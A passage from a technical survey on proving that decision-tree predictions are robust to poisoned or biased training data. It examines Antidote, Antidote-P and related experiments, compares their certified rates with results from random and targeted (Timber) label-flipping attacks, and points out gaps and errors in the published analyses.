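The largest budget that Drews and colleagues mention is 192, or 1.5% of the data, for one image of a seven, and the proof took 90 seconds. They do not give the tree's depth or the version of the images. Since this proof took much less time than the 38 proofs above, even though its budget was three times as large, it probably used a shallower tree or the binary images. The budget of 192 is halfway between 128 and 256, so it probably came from the binary search, after every image had failed at 256.

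The binary images are easier to analyze, and Antidote could go deeper. The published results for the larger budgets are:

| Images | Depth | Budget | Share of training data | Domain | Proofs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued | 2 | 64 | 0.49% | Either | 38 |
| Binary | 3 | 64 | 0.49% | Disjunctive | 52 |
| Binary | 3 | 64 | 0.49% | Box | 15 |
| Binary | 4 | 64 | 0.49% | Box | 15 |
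| Binary | 4 | 128 | 0.98% | Box | 1 |
| Binary | 4 | 128 | 0.98% | Disjunctive | 0 |

The three-level tree in the second row is 97.8% accurate, and about half of its predictions provably do not depend on any 64 of the training images. Drews and colleagues conclude that tree learning is sometimes stable, despite its reputation for instability. Their evidence supports this for individual predictions, but not for the trees themselves.

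### Large numbers of training sets, small budgets

Drews and colleagues emphasize how many training sets each proof covers. On MNIST, a proof covers more than 10¹⁷⁴ training sets for a budget of 64 and about 10⁴³² for a budget of 192. Retraining on all of them is impossible, but their number is a poor measure of how much tampering a prediction can withstand.

The number of candidate training sets grows very fast with the size of the original set, even if the attacker controls only a tiny part of it. The 120 training points of Iris have 2¹²⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁶. On MNIST, a budget of 11 points, less than 0.1% of the data, gives about 10³⁷ candidates. A proof for that budget would therefore cover more training sets than a proof that an Iris prediction survives the removal of any number of points.

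The poisoning budget is more informative as a share of the training data, and the published shares for MNIST range from 0.5% to 1.5%. An attacker who can write to a crowdsourced dataset might contribute more than that.

Even if all 64 suspect images were in one leaf of a two-level tree, they would make up only about 2% of an average leaf. The MNIST trees are so accurate that many of their leaves must be nearly pure, and 2% is far too little to change the majority in such a leaf. The harder part of the proof is showing that 64 images cannot redirect the input to a leaf with a different label.

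### What the disjunctive domain costs

On binary MNIST with three levels and a budget of 64, the two domains compare as follows:

| | Box | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs out of 100 | 15 | 52 |
| Average time | 0.7 s | 32 s |
| Average peak memory | 150 MB | 1,650 MB |

Keeping the cases separate gives about three and a half times as many proofs but takes 46 times the computing time and 11 times the memory. No run timed out in either domain, so the additional proofs here come entirely from better precision. The longer computing time is acceptable because a certificate still takes only half a minute.

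Another level of splits makes the analysis much slower. For the same images and budget, the disjunctive domain takes an average of 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 seconds at depth 2, 32 seconds at depth 3 and 933 seconds at depth 4. We can use these times to estimate roughly how fast the cases multiply. The first level takes 0.3 seconds for a single case with all 13,007 images, and later cases should each take less time because they contain fewer images. The third level adds about 31 seconds, which suggests at least 100 cases, and the fourth adds about 900 seconds, which suggests at least 3,000.

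The second level adds only 0.2 seconds, so few splits can be possible at the root, where 64 suspect images have the least influence.

A larger budget also slows the disjunctive domain, because it widens the score intervals, leaving more possible splits to follow. Time and memory grow exponentially with the budget. At depth 4, raising the budget from 64 to 128 makes every disjunctive run exceed the one-hour limit.

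The box domain can still finish such runs, and at depth 4 with a budget of 128 it proved one prediction that the disjunctive domain could not. It also finished in about 0.7 seconds on the other 14 images that had succeeded at a budget of 64, but it was too imprecise to prove their predictions. Because the disjunctive domain runs out of time at this depth and budget, these results are the clearest evidence in the evaluation for merging only some of the cases.

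Over all five datasets, 95% of the box runs finished within 20 seconds and the longest took 232 seconds. Drews and colleagues warn that this comparison makes the box domain look better than it is. The box domain fails at smaller budgets, and the search drops an input after a failure, so the box runs leave out many of the hardest problems.

In their later article in *Communications of the ACM*, Drews and colleagues say that tree depth and the number of poisoned points matter most for scaling up. However, some of the difficulty may come from the published score intervals, and exact score ranges might reduce it on MNIST as they did in the running example.

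### The effect of real-valued features

The two versions of MNIST contain the same images, so comparing them shows how much real-valued features slow Antidote down. At depth 2 with a budget of 64, the average time is about half a second for binary pixels and about 800 seconds for real-valued ones. At depth 3, every disjunctive run on the real-valued images timed out at a budget of 0.05% (six or seven images).

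One reason is the number of tests. Binary pixels allow one test each, or 784 in total, while pixels with 256 possible brightness values allow up to 255 thresholds each, or almost 200,000 in total. Neighboring thresholds also divide the images in nearly the same way, so their scores are close. If one threshold could be the best split, its neighbors probably could be too, and the disjunctive domain has to follow each separately.

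At depth 2, real-valued pixels raise accuracy only from 97.4% to 97.6%, a difference of about four of the 2,163 test images. A user who needs certificates would do better to convert the pixels to binary values first. This conversion does not weaken the guarantee, because the cut-off of 128 is fixed in advance and an attacker cannot move it by adding images. If the user chose the cut-off from the training data, an attacker could influence it, and the analysis would have to allow for that.

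The smaller datasets also suggest that the number of tests matters more than the number of training points. Drews and colleagues compared running times for the disjunctive domain at depth 3, with a budget as close to 0.5% as still allowed at least one proof:

| Dataset | 0.5% of the training points | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.6 | 0.1 s |
| Mammographic Masses | 3.3 | 0.2 s |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 2.3 | 26 s |
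| MNIST, binary | 65 | 32 s |

Antidote takes almost as long on Wisconsin Breast Cancer as on binary MNIST, although Wisconsin has 456 training points instead of 13,007 and a poisoning budget of only about two points instead of 64. Wisconsin has 30 real-valued features, each with up to 455 thresholds, so the learner may have up to 13,650 tests to choose from. Mammographic Masses has more training points than Wisconsin but only five features, and Antidote runs over 100 times as fast on it.

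### Small datasets and the tied leaf in Iris

A percentage can make a poisoning budget look larger than it is on a small dataset. Drews and colleagues mark 1% in their plots as a visual aid. That is 130 images on MNIST, but between six and seven points on Mammographic Masses, between four and five on Wisconsin Breast Cancer, and just over one on Iris. Proofs at 1% on the three smaller datasets would rule out successful attacks only by someone who contributed six points or fewer.

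The plots extend to larger budgets. Drews's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation*, includes the same evaluation and plots the Iris results on an axis marked from 0 to 6, which is 5% of that training set. The axes for the two cancer datasets are marked up to 64, which is 10% of the points in Mammographic Masses and 14% of those in Wisconsin. These are the largest budgets the search reached at any tree depth, and Antidote failed to prove most predictions robust at much smaller budgets.

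Oddly, Antidote could prove almost nothing on Iris at depth 1. Drews and colleagues explain that one of the tree's two leaves is split evenly between two species, so a single training point can change the label of every input that reaches that leaf.

The 20% accuracy at this depth fits that explanation. The full dataset has 50 flowers of each species. If the random test set contained 6 *setosa* and 12 of each other species, the training set would have 44 *setosa* and 38 of each other species. A single split can separate *setosa* completely, which leaves a tie of 38 to 38 in the other leaf. If tied predictions count as errors, the tree labels only the 6 *setosa* among the 30 test flowers correctly, which is 20%.

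Antidote correctly issues no certificates in this case. The learner may break a tie either way, so the labels in that leaf are not robust even for a budget of 0. A second level of splits lets the learner separate the two tied species, which raises the accuracy to 90% and makes the predictions more stable. This is an exception to the rule that deeper trees are harder to certify.

### Do four points defeat a four-level tree?

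Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, conclude from these experiments that for trees of depth 4, only four samples are often enough to reduce the accuracy guarantees to zero. The comparison matters to them because they propose a different kind of tree learner, which adds randomness to limit the influence of each training point.

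On binary MNIST at depth 4, Antidote's box domain alone proved 15 of the 100 test predictions robust to 64 poisoned training points, and one robust to 128. Guaranteed accuracy includes only predictions that are both robust and correct. The tree mislabels fewer than 2% of the test images, so nearly all of the 15 are probably correct. The guaranteed accuracy at 64 points is therefore low but not zero, and it must be at least as high at four points.

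The claim is more plausible for the other datasets. On Iris, the plots suggest few, if any, proofs beyond a budget of 6 at any depth. A full four-level tree would divide the 120 training points among 16 leaves, an average of seven or eight per leaf, so four deletions could remove about half the points in a leaf. On the two cancer datasets, the running-time comparison at depth 3 used budgets of only about two or three points, and another level of splits generally makes proofs harder. On real-valued MNIST, the disjunctive domain already timed out on every image at depth 3 with six or seven suspect points, and a fourth level would add more work.

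The word "often" is therefore fair for small datasets and real-valued features, but not for four-level trees in general. Vos and colleagues are also describing what Antidote could guarantee, not what four malicious points could do. On real-valued MNIST, the guarantee disappears because the analysis takes more than an hour and times out, which is no evidence that six or seven images out of 13,007 could change even one prediction.

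## Added points, flipped labels and targeted changes

Every certificate so far covers only training sets made by removing points from the received one. It does not help if someone has changed labels or if new contributors are about to add to a trusted dataset. Antidote-P, Meyer and colleagues' extension of Antidote, covers both cases. The user describes how the received training set T may differ from the clean one, and the tool tries to prove that a prediction is the same for every training set that fits the description.

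Meyer and colleagues call this description a bias model because they had social biases in mind as well as attacks. A bias model B maps T to a collection of training sets, B(T), which replaces the perturbed set Δn(T). The prediction for an input is robust if every training set in B(T) leads to the same label.

### Three basic bias models

The missing-data model assumes that up to m points are absent from T:

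missₘ(T) = {T′ ⊇ T : |T′ \ T| ≤ m}.

A survey that skips low-income neighborhoods could produce a gap of this kind. The missing points may have any feature values and any label.

The label-flipping model, flipₗ(T), contains every training set that has the same inputs as T and differs from it in at most l labels. It suits cases where the features are trustworthy but some labels may not be, for instance because managers in some departments consistently gave women low performance scores.

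The fake-data model, fakeₖ(T), contains every training set made by removing at most k points from T. It is the same as Δk(T), the model Antidote uses.

The names describe what is wrong with T, and the candidates are the sets T might have been without that fault. If T is missing points, the candidates therefore have extra ones. For the 13-point set, fake₂ and flip₂ each give 92 candidates, since both involve choosing at most two of the 13 points. If x can be any real number, miss₁ gives infinitely many.

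Unlike Antidote, the missing-data model also provides a guarantee about future contributions. If T is clean and attackers may add up to m points to it, every training set they can produce is in missₘ(T), so a certificate guarantees that the prediction will stay the same after retraining on the larger dataset. A label-flipping certificate covers both past and future tampering, because if T′ differs from T in at most l labels, T also differs from T′ in at most l labels.

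### Limiting the changes to a group

Each model has a targeted version, which restricts the changes to points that satisfy a condition g on the features, the label or both.

Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with nine job applicants and their test scores. The applicants who scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 were rejected, and those who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9 were accepted. A one-level tree splits at a score of 3 and accepts everyone above it, because four of those five applicants were accepted. The bias model is that at most one Black applicant was wrongly rejected. Two of the rejected applicants are Black, with scores of 1 and 8, so there are only three possible training sets: T itself and the two versions of T with one of those labels changed.

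The learner still splits at 3 on all three candidates. The share of applicants scoring above 3 who were accepted lies in [4/5, 1], so the tree accepts a new applicant with a score of 7 whichever candidate is correct.

Targets can also express which points might be malicious, which Antidote's pair ⟨T, n⟩ cannot. In the earlier example, at most two of the four points above 10 were malicious and all the others were trustworthy. Antidote had to cover 92 training sets, but a fake-data model with the target x > 10 describes exactly the 11 that were possible.

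### Combining models

A composite model combines several basic models, for example up to 2 missing points and up to 1 fake one. Antidote-P always applies additions first, then flips, then removals.

This order matters because a step can only change points that are already there. Suppose one woman with a positive label may be missing from the data, and one woman's label may be wrong. If the addition comes first, the flip can change the new woman's label to negative, but if the flip comes first, she must keep her positive label and the analysis would leave out some possible training sets. Meyer and colleagues check the five other orders and show that the fixed order can produce every training set they can.

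Several models of the same kind can be applied in any order, unless a flip targets points by label, because an earlier flip may then change which points a later one can target.

To compute with several models of the same kind, Antidote-P adds their budgets and merges their targets. For example, if up to 2 women's labels and up to 10 men's labels may be wrong, the merged model allows any 12 labels to change. This is sound but also covers training sets the user had ruled out, such as those with 12 wrong women's labels.

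### Intervals for the class shares

Antidote-P follows the same steps as Antidote but uses new rules for the operations that depend on the kind of change. The most important rule gives the range of each class's share.

Take a group of N points, of which cᵢ have label i, and suppose that up to m points are missing. Let a be the number of missing points with label i and b the number with other labels. The true share of class i is

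F(a, b) = (cᵢ + a) / (N + a + b).

To find its range, treat a and b as real numbers and differentiate:

∂F/∂a = (N − cᵢ + b) / (N + a + b)²

∂F/∂b = −(cᵢ + a) / (N + a + b)².

The first of the two derivatives is never negative, because cᵢ is at most N, and the second is never positive. So the share is lowest when all m missing points have other labels and highest when they all have label i. This gives the interval [cᵢ/(N + m), (cᵢ + m)/(N + m)], which is exact because each end is the share for some candidate.

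The same reasoning gives the intervals for flips and removals. The last column applies each rule to the white share of the nine points at or below 10, seven of which are white, with a budget of 2:

| Change | Lowest share of class i | Highest share of class i | White share, 7 of 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up to m points | cᵢ / (N + m) | (cᵢ + m) / (N + m) | [7/11, 9/11] |
| Flip up to l labels | (cᵢ − l) / N, or 0 if negative | (cᵢ + l) / N, or 1 if greater | [5/9, 1] |
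| Remove up to k points | (cᵢ − k) / (N − k), or 0 if negative | cᵢ / (N − k), or 1 if greater | [5/7, 1] |

These intervals are narrower when the changes are targeted. If only points with label i can be missing, adding them cannot lower that class's share, so the lower end of its interval rises to cᵢ/N. For flips and removals, the budget for each class cannot exceed the number of eligible points with that label.

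### Why composites are not exact

For a composite, let lᵢ and kᵢ be the largest numbers of points with label i that the model allows us to relabel and remove. Meyer and colleagues combine all the changes that lower the share of class i, which gives a lower bound of

(cᵢ − lᵢ − kᵢ) / (N − kᵢ + m).

The upper bound combines all the changes that raise it. Both bounds are sound, but they may combine changes that can't happen together. Suppose that, among the nine points at or below 10, only the white point at 10 is suspect, and that it may be either mislabeled or fake. The formula subtracts that point from the white count twice and gives a lowest white share of (7 − 1 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 5/8. The real minimum is 6/9, which we get by changing the label to black, since removing the point gives 6/8.

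Meyer and colleagues give another example, with missing points and flips, where the formula from their soundness proof produces a minimum of 0 but the true value is 1/9. The formula treats the missing points as already belonging to the other class, but also lets one of them use up a flip.

### Why a flip does more damage than an addition

Flipping a point's label has the same effect as removing the point and adding it back with a different label. Meyer and colleagues use this to explain why flips lower certified rates more than additions do. In a leaf, each addition or removal can reduce the leading class's margin by one point, and each flip can reduce it by two. The table of intervals implies that the leaf's label is safe from m additions if the margin is more than m, but safe from l flips only if it is more than 2l.

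Flips also make it harder to determine the split. A side's contribution to the split score never falls when the side gains a point, so additions can only raise a test's score and removals can only lower it, while a flip can do either. With one change, the exact score range for x ≤ 10 is [1.75, 3.11] for a removal, [3.11, 4.71] for an addition and [1.78, 4.61] for a flip.

Removals lower the other tests' lower bounds but don't change the cut-off for possible splits, while additions only raise the cut-off. Flips lower the bounds and raise the cut-off, so more tests remain possible splits.

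In the running example, with exact score ranges, one missing point leaves x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 as possible splits. Input 5 satisfies all three, and white leads by at least 4 in each case, so the prediction is robust. The proof also succeeds for two missing points, as it did for two removals.

The analysis fails for one flipped label. If the label at 0 is wrong, x ≤ 3 could score as little as 4.44, which is below the cut-off of 4.61, so the analysis must consider that split. The input does not satisfy x ≤ 3, so the split places it among four white and five black points. But x ≤ 10 would score 1.78 on the same training set, and the learner would choose it instead. The analysis misses this because it computes the score ranges of the two splits separately. Retraining on each of the 14 candidate training sets labels the input white every time.

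These calculations use exact ranges. Antidote-P uses the published interval arithmetic, which already fails to prove this prediction for one missing point.

### Infinitely many candidates

With real-valued features, missₘ(T) is infinite, so retraining the learner on every training set in it is impossible even in principle. The abstract analysis needs no extra work, because the learner's scores depend only on the number of points of each class on each side of a test. For the test x ≤ 10, a missing point is either white or black and falls on one side or the other, so the infinitely many possible points have only four different effects on the score, and the interval covers all four.

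Antidote-P also has to follow the missing points down the tree. For flips and removals, it filters T and applies the same bias model to what is left. For missing points, it adds the test to the target:

missₘ with target g, restricted to φ = missₘ with target (g and φ), applied to T_φ.

Without this change, the candidates for the passing side would include some with extra points that fail the test, even though such points could never reach that side. This would be sound but imprecise.

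The published class-share formulas don't fully use this. Suppose all the missing points are known to have x > 10. After the split at x ≤ 10, the target for the passing side is x > 10 and x ≤ 10, which no point can satisfy, so the white share there is exactly 7/9. But the formulas for missing points use only the part of the target that concerns labels, so they would still allow m additions on that side and widen the interval. A tool could avoid this by checking whether any point can satisfy the target.

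### Added points and new thresholds

Meyer and colleagues prove that the analysis is sound for a learner with a fixed set of tests, Φ. Their proof compares the test the learner chooses on a candidate with the one that sets the cut-off, and they assume that Φ contains both. This assumption holds for yes-or-no features, such as the pixels in binary MNIST, because adding an image cannot create a new test.

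If a learner places thresholds midway between neighbouring training values, a missing point could create a threshold that T does not produce. A certificate can then be wrong if the tool checks only one threshold for each gap in the data.

Suppose such a learner receives the 13-point set, which is missing at most one black point. Its best threshold is 10.5, so it labels the input 10.4 white. With exact score ranges, the only other possible threshold from T is 11.5. The input passes both tests, and white leads by at least 4, so the proof appears to succeed. But if the missing black point is at 10.2, the learner can split between 10 and 10.2. It then chooses the threshold 10.1, so the input fails the test and is labeled black.

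The symbolic tests that Drews and colleagues introduced for Antidote fix the problem. The test x ≤ [10, 11) evaluates to "maybe" for 10.4, so the analysis follows both sides, finds two different labels and issues no certificate. The score intervals can stay the same, because they already allow the missing points to fall on either side of the split.

The tool would also have to consider thresholds beyond the smallest and largest values in T, where a missing point could be alone on one side. In the 13-point set, it can rule out these thresholds when one point is missing, because they score at least 6.46, above the cut-off of 4.71.

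Meyer and colleagues do not discuss thresholds created by missing points. They mention that their implementation combines tests that divide T identically, such as "score ≤ 3" and "score ≤ 4" in the hiring example. Those two tests divide a candidate training set differently if it includes a missing applicant with a score of 4.

The effect on their results is probably small. Flipping labels leaves all the feature values unchanged, so it creates no new thresholds. Even with missing points, an input is affected only if one of its values falls strictly between two neighbouring training values. COMPAS has only 53 different feature values, so most of its test inputs probably have no such value.

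### Certified rates on four datasets

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on three datasets common in fairness research and the binary MNIST images of ones and sevens. Adult Income has 32,561 training points, COMPAS has 4,629 and Drug Consumption has 1,262. For each dataset, they chose the smallest tree depth at which another level would improve accuracy by no more than 1%. This gave two levels for Adult Income (83% accurate) and MNIST (97%), and one level for COMPAS (64%) and Drug Consumption (76%).

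The next table gives the percentage of test inputs whose predictions Antidote-P certified. The budgets are percentages of the training set:

| Dataset | Change | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | Missing points | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Drug Consumption | Flipped labels | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | Missing points | 89.0 | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
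| COMPAS | Flipped labels | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult Income | Missing points | 96.0 | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | out of memory |
| Adult Income | Flipped labels | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory |
| MNIST, binary | Missing points | 100 | 100 | 93 | 88 | 68 |
| MNIST, binary | Flipped labels | 100 | 95 | 88 | 70 | 38 |

On the three fairness datasets, the highest rate was 98.8%, for Adult Income when up to 0.05% of the data is missing and all the missing people are women with the negative label. The lowest was 3%, for flipped labels on COMPAS.

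The same percentage corresponds to very different numbers of people in each dataset. A budget of 0.2% is about 65 people in Adult Income, nine in COMPAS and two or three in Drug Consumption. At 0.05%, the budget for Drug Consumption is less than one person, so its first column provides little information.

At the same budget, flips never gave a higher certified rate than missing points. But with half as many flips as missing points, the rate was always at least as high. On COMPAS, for instance, it was 71.5% for 0.1% flips and 52.9% for 0.2% missing points. A flip is therefore more damaging than one addition but, in these results, no more damaging than two. This makes sense because an added point can have any features, while a flip has to use a point already in the data.

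Meyer and colleagues also compared flips with a composite of missing and fake points. Removing one point and adding another can imitate any flip, so the composite with 0.1% of each covers every change possible with 0.1% flips. On COMPAS, the certified rate was 71.5% for flips alone and 52.9% for the composite. Their text gives 50.5% for the composite, but their table lists that as the rate for missing points combined with flips. The flip-only model is therefore the better choice for a user who trusts the features but not the labels.

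On COMPAS, limiting the flips to Black people with the positive label also raised the certified rate, from 47.8% to 71.5% at 0.2% poisoning and from 3.0% to 24.2% at 1%.

The rates often stay level and then drop suddenly. On Drug Consumption, the rate for flips fell from 85.1% at a budget of 0.7% (about nine people) to 7.1% at 1% (about 13). Such drops are likely with one-level trees because inputs with the same outcomes on all the possible tests get the same result. If a larger budget adds one more possible split, a group of proofs can fail at once.

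### Split quality, depth and cost

Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well the best first split separates the labels. Divided by the number of training points, that split's score is lowest on Adult Income (0.30), higher on Drug Consumption (0.35) and highest on COMPAS (0.45). The maximum for two classes is 0.5, so the best split on COMPAS barely separates the labels.

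With two levels for each dataset and 0.2% label flips, the certified rates are 70.2% for Adult Income, 55.9% for Drug Consumption and 27.7% for COMPAS, which is the order the explanation predicts. In the main results, Drug Consumption has a higher certified rate than Adult Income despite its worse split, but those results use one level for Drug Consumption and two for Adult Income.

Depth has a large effect of its own:

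| Flipped labels | COMPAS, depth 1, 2, 3 (%) | Drug Consumption, depth 1, 2, 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71.5, 51.5, 34.0 | 94.5, 83.8, 8.5 |
| 0.2% | 47.8, 27.7, 23.9 | 94.5, 55.9, 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 9.3, 2.5, 0.7 | 85.1, 27.5, 0.5 |
| 1% | 3.0, 0.7, 0 | 7.1, 0.8, 0 |

In Drug Consumption, 0.1% is about one person. With three levels, Antidote-P could certify fewer than a tenth of the predictions against that much mislabeling. The extra levels hardly improve accuracy on these datasets, so a user who needs certificates has little reason to choose a deeper tree.

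The cost of a certificate also depends heavily on the dataset. Most inputs outside Adult Income took less than a tenth of a second. For Adult Income, with two levels and flipped labels, the requirements for one input were:

| Flipped labels | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.2% | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3% | 210 | 3.6 |
| 0.4% | 810 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 1,800 | 21 |
| 0.6% | 5,200 | 60 |

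The time increases more than a hundredfold from 0.1% to 0.2%, while the certified rate falls only from 72.9% to 70.2%. Each further 0.1% multiplies the time by two to four. At 0.6%, one certificate takes almost an hour and a half. Adult Income has no result for flips at 0.7% or above because the experiments had a 96 GB limit.

Meyer and colleagues blame the number of possible tests, since Adult Income has about 100 times as many different feature values as Drug Consumption. In the disjunctive domain, more possible tests can increase both running time and memory use.

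### Differences between demographic groups

On COMPAS, the certified rate depended strongly on race. With 0.4% of labels flipped, or about 18 people's labels, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the gap to how well the first split separates the labels within each group. The same test is the best first split for every combination of race and gender, but it separates the labels of White women better (a score of 0.41 per person) than those of Black people (0.46). They conclude that the tree's predictions about Black people are more likely to be vulnerable to biased data. A random search for training sets that change a prediction also succeeded more often for Black people.

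This explanation seems incomplete, because the learner builds a single tree from everyone's data, and a leaf's label depends on all the people in it. There may be a more direct reason. With one level of splits, a person's features affect the analysis only through their answers to the tests it keeps as possible splits. Antidote-P certified no Black person, whatever their other features, so one of those tests was probably race. If the labels on the Black side of that split were close to evenly mixed, no proof for a Black person could succeed. The learner might never choose that split, since the analysis can keep tests that the learner wouldn't choose on any candidate training set.

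The other datasets had smaller gaps. On Adult Income, the certified rate for Black men was about five percentage points lower than for other groups. At larger budgets, the rate for White women was also about five points lower than for White men or Black women. On Drug Consumption, men and women had similar rates. Meyer and colleagues did not compare racial groups there because more than 91% of the people in the dataset are White.

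The gaps on COMPAS also depended on whose labels the user suspected. Meyer and colleagues first assumed that excessive policing had led to wrong positive labels for Black people. At a budget of 0.4%, about half the predictions in every group were robust. But at budgets from 1.1% to at least 10.8%, the tool certified predictions for 32.9% of White people and no Black people.

They then assumed instead that White people had been policed too little, so that some of their negative labels were wrong. The gaps almost disappeared, and Black men became the group with the highest certified rate. A possible split on race would help explain this reversal, because flips limited to one race cannot change the labels on the other side of the split.

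Both assumptions describe unequal policing, and the training data alone cannot show which is right. Meyer and colleagues call for more experiments on why the results differ so much and whether they would hold for other splits into training and test data.

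## Are unproved predictions really vulnerable?

A proof can fail because some candidate training set changes the prediction, or because the analysis is too coarse to show that none does. Both happen in the 13-point example with a budget of 3. Deleting the points at 12, 13 and 14 can change the label of the input 18, so no sound tool could certify that prediction. The input 5 is classified as white with every candidate training set, but its proof fails even with exact score ranges. Antidote's result is "not proved" in both cases.

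A prediction is vulnerable if there is a counterexample, meaning a candidate training set on which the learner gives the input a different label. Anyone can check a counterexample by retraining once. If a tool certifies a share C of the predictions as robust and a search finds counterexamples for a share F, the share that is actually robust lies between C and 1 − F. The remaining 1 − C − F are undecided.

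### Random testing on COMPAS

Meyer and colleagues measured this undecided region on COMPAS. They took 100 random test inputs and tried 10,000 random perturbations of the training set for each of four label-flipping budgets. They trained a new tree on each perturbed set and checked whether the prediction changed.

| Flipped labels | Approximate number of labels | Certified (%) | Counterexample found (%) | Undecided (%) |
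|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23 | 9.3 | 4 | 86.7 |
| 1% | 46 | 3.0 | 15 | 82 |
| 2% | 93 | at most 3.0 | 27 | 70 to 73 |
| 3% | 139 | 0 | 32 | 68 |

The undecided shares are very large, though approximate, because the certified rates come from the whole test set and the counterexamples from a sample of 100. With 0.5% of the labels flipped, the truly robust share could be anywhere from about 9% to 96%. As the budget grows, the proofs cover fewer predictions, so the undecided share shrinks only because the random search finds counterexamples more often.

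With 3% of the labels flipped, the search found a counterexample for half of the Black women in the sample and 37% of the Black men, but for fewer than 30% of White people of either gender. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence that the lower certified rates for Black people come from the data and not from the abstraction. The results support this, but the sample of 100 has few people in each group. The results for different people are also not independent, because in a one-level tree, changing one leaf's label gives a counterexample for everyone in that leaf.

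### What random flips miss

Each counterexample proves that a prediction is vulnerable, but a failed random search is only weak evidence that a prediction is robust, because an attacker needs just one successful perturbation. If 10,000 random perturbations all leave a prediction unchanged, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of perturbations would change it. There are about 10⁶² ways to flip 23 of the 4,629 labels in COMPAS, so some 10⁵⁸ of them could still change the prediction.

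Successful attacks also tend to differ from random ones. Suppose a leaf holds half of the COMPAS training points and its majority label leads by 200. An attacker with 139 flips can use them all on majority points in that leaf. Each flip lowers the lead by 2, so together they lower it by 278, enough to reverse it.

If the 139 flips are random, about half fall outside the leaf. Those inside change points of both labels almost equally often, and flipping a minority point raises the lead. On average, the lead falls by only 12, with a standard deviation of about 16. The most extreme of 10,000 trials would usually be within four standard deviations of the average, so the lead would almost never fall by more than about 80. Random testing would therefore miss this attack, although it is easy to find by looking at the leaf.

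The attacker could also change the split, and random flips can do this if two splits have nearly equal scores. The counterexamples that Meyer and colleagues found therefore probably come from near ties, either between splits or between the labels in a leaf. The number of counterexamples is a lower bound on the number of vulnerable predictions, which could be much higher. Meyer and colleagues recommend that future work search for counterexamples more intelligently than by random testing.

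### Timber's targeted search

Timber, the attack that Calzavara and colleagues designed for decision trees, chooses label flips by their effect on accuracy. It builds on a greedy method that flips each training label in turn, retrains the tree each time, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeats until the budget runs out. With 5,000 training points and 500 flips, the greedy method could require growing 2.5 million trees.

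Timber saves time by retraining only the part of the tree that a flip can affect. For each node, it marks a training point as stable if flipping that point's label would leave the node's best split unchanged. This is quick to compute because, with two labels and two sides to a split, a single flip can affect the split in only four ways. Timber scores splits by information gain, which is the drop in entropy, instead of Gini impurity. In one of the paper's examples, the best split has an information gain of 0.16, and the four possible flips change it to 0.05, 0.07, 0.31 or 0.44.

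To test a flip, Timber follows the point down from the root to the first node that is not stable, and retrains the subtree from there. In a tree built from 1,000 points, for example, a flip might leave the root's split unchanged but change the split at a node below it with 400 points. Timber then retrains on those 400. It makes the same choices as the simple greedy method, but on Spambase, a dataset of emails, it took about three hours instead of seven.

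Calzavara and colleagues measured the damage on random forests, not single trees. They allowed the attacker to flip labels in one class only, up to 10% of the training set:

| Dataset | Trees in the forest | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Wine | 14 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Spambase | 15 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | 14 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

They also tried random flips but left them out of the comparison because the flips performed so poorly. This supports the suspicion that random testing on COMPAS missed many vulnerable predictions.

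The accuracy figures also give a lower bound on vulnerability. If accuracy falls by 25 percentage points, at least 25% of the test predictions changed, and the poisoned training set is a counterexample for each of them. So with 10% of the labels flipped, at least a quarter of the forest's predictions on Breast Cancer and 8% of those on Musk2 are not robust.

The true shares are probably higher, because Timber searches for one set of flips that does the most damage overall. An attacker targeting a single input could choose different flips. Calzavara and colleagues leave attacks on specific predictions to future work, so nobody has yet used Timber to shrink the undecided region directly.

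Breast Cancer is the same dataset as the Wisconsin data in Antidote's evaluation, so the budgets used for proofs and attacks can be roughly compared. Antidote's running-time comparison for three-level trees used a budget of about two removed points, while Timber's 10% is about 45 flipped labels. The models and the kinds of tampering differ, so these numbers do not bound the same quantity, but neither result shows much about whether predictions are vulnerable across the wide range of budgets between them.

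Adapting Timber to one input would make each step take less computation, since only the nodes on that input's path matter. But it would need a different measure of progress, because a single flip rarely changes the input's label and most flips would therefore score the same. The attack could instead choose the flip that most reduces the leading label's margin in the input's leaf.

For a budget of one flip, retraining once for each of the 4,629 COMPAS labels would settle whether any flip changes a given prediction, and Timber's stable points would make this faster. This approach does not extend to larger budgets, because two flips that are harmless separately can change a split together.

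### Theory of noise tolerance

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, prove that greedy tree learning is robust in one sense, though the results so far might suggest it is fragile. They consider an attacker who sees the training sample and may replace any fraction η of it with arbitrary points, changing features as well as labels. Under certain conditions, a tree grown from the corrupted sample still has low error on clean data.

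The main condition is that useful tests never run out. Let y be the label, 0 or 1, and let h be the result of a test, also 0 or 1. In every group of clean data that a tree could create by splitting, some available test must satisfy

|Cov(h, y)| ≥ γ · Var(y).

Dividing by Var(y) shows that the share of points that pass the test must differ between label 1 and label 0 by at least γ. For γ = 0.2, it would be enough if 60% of one class and 40% of the other passed.

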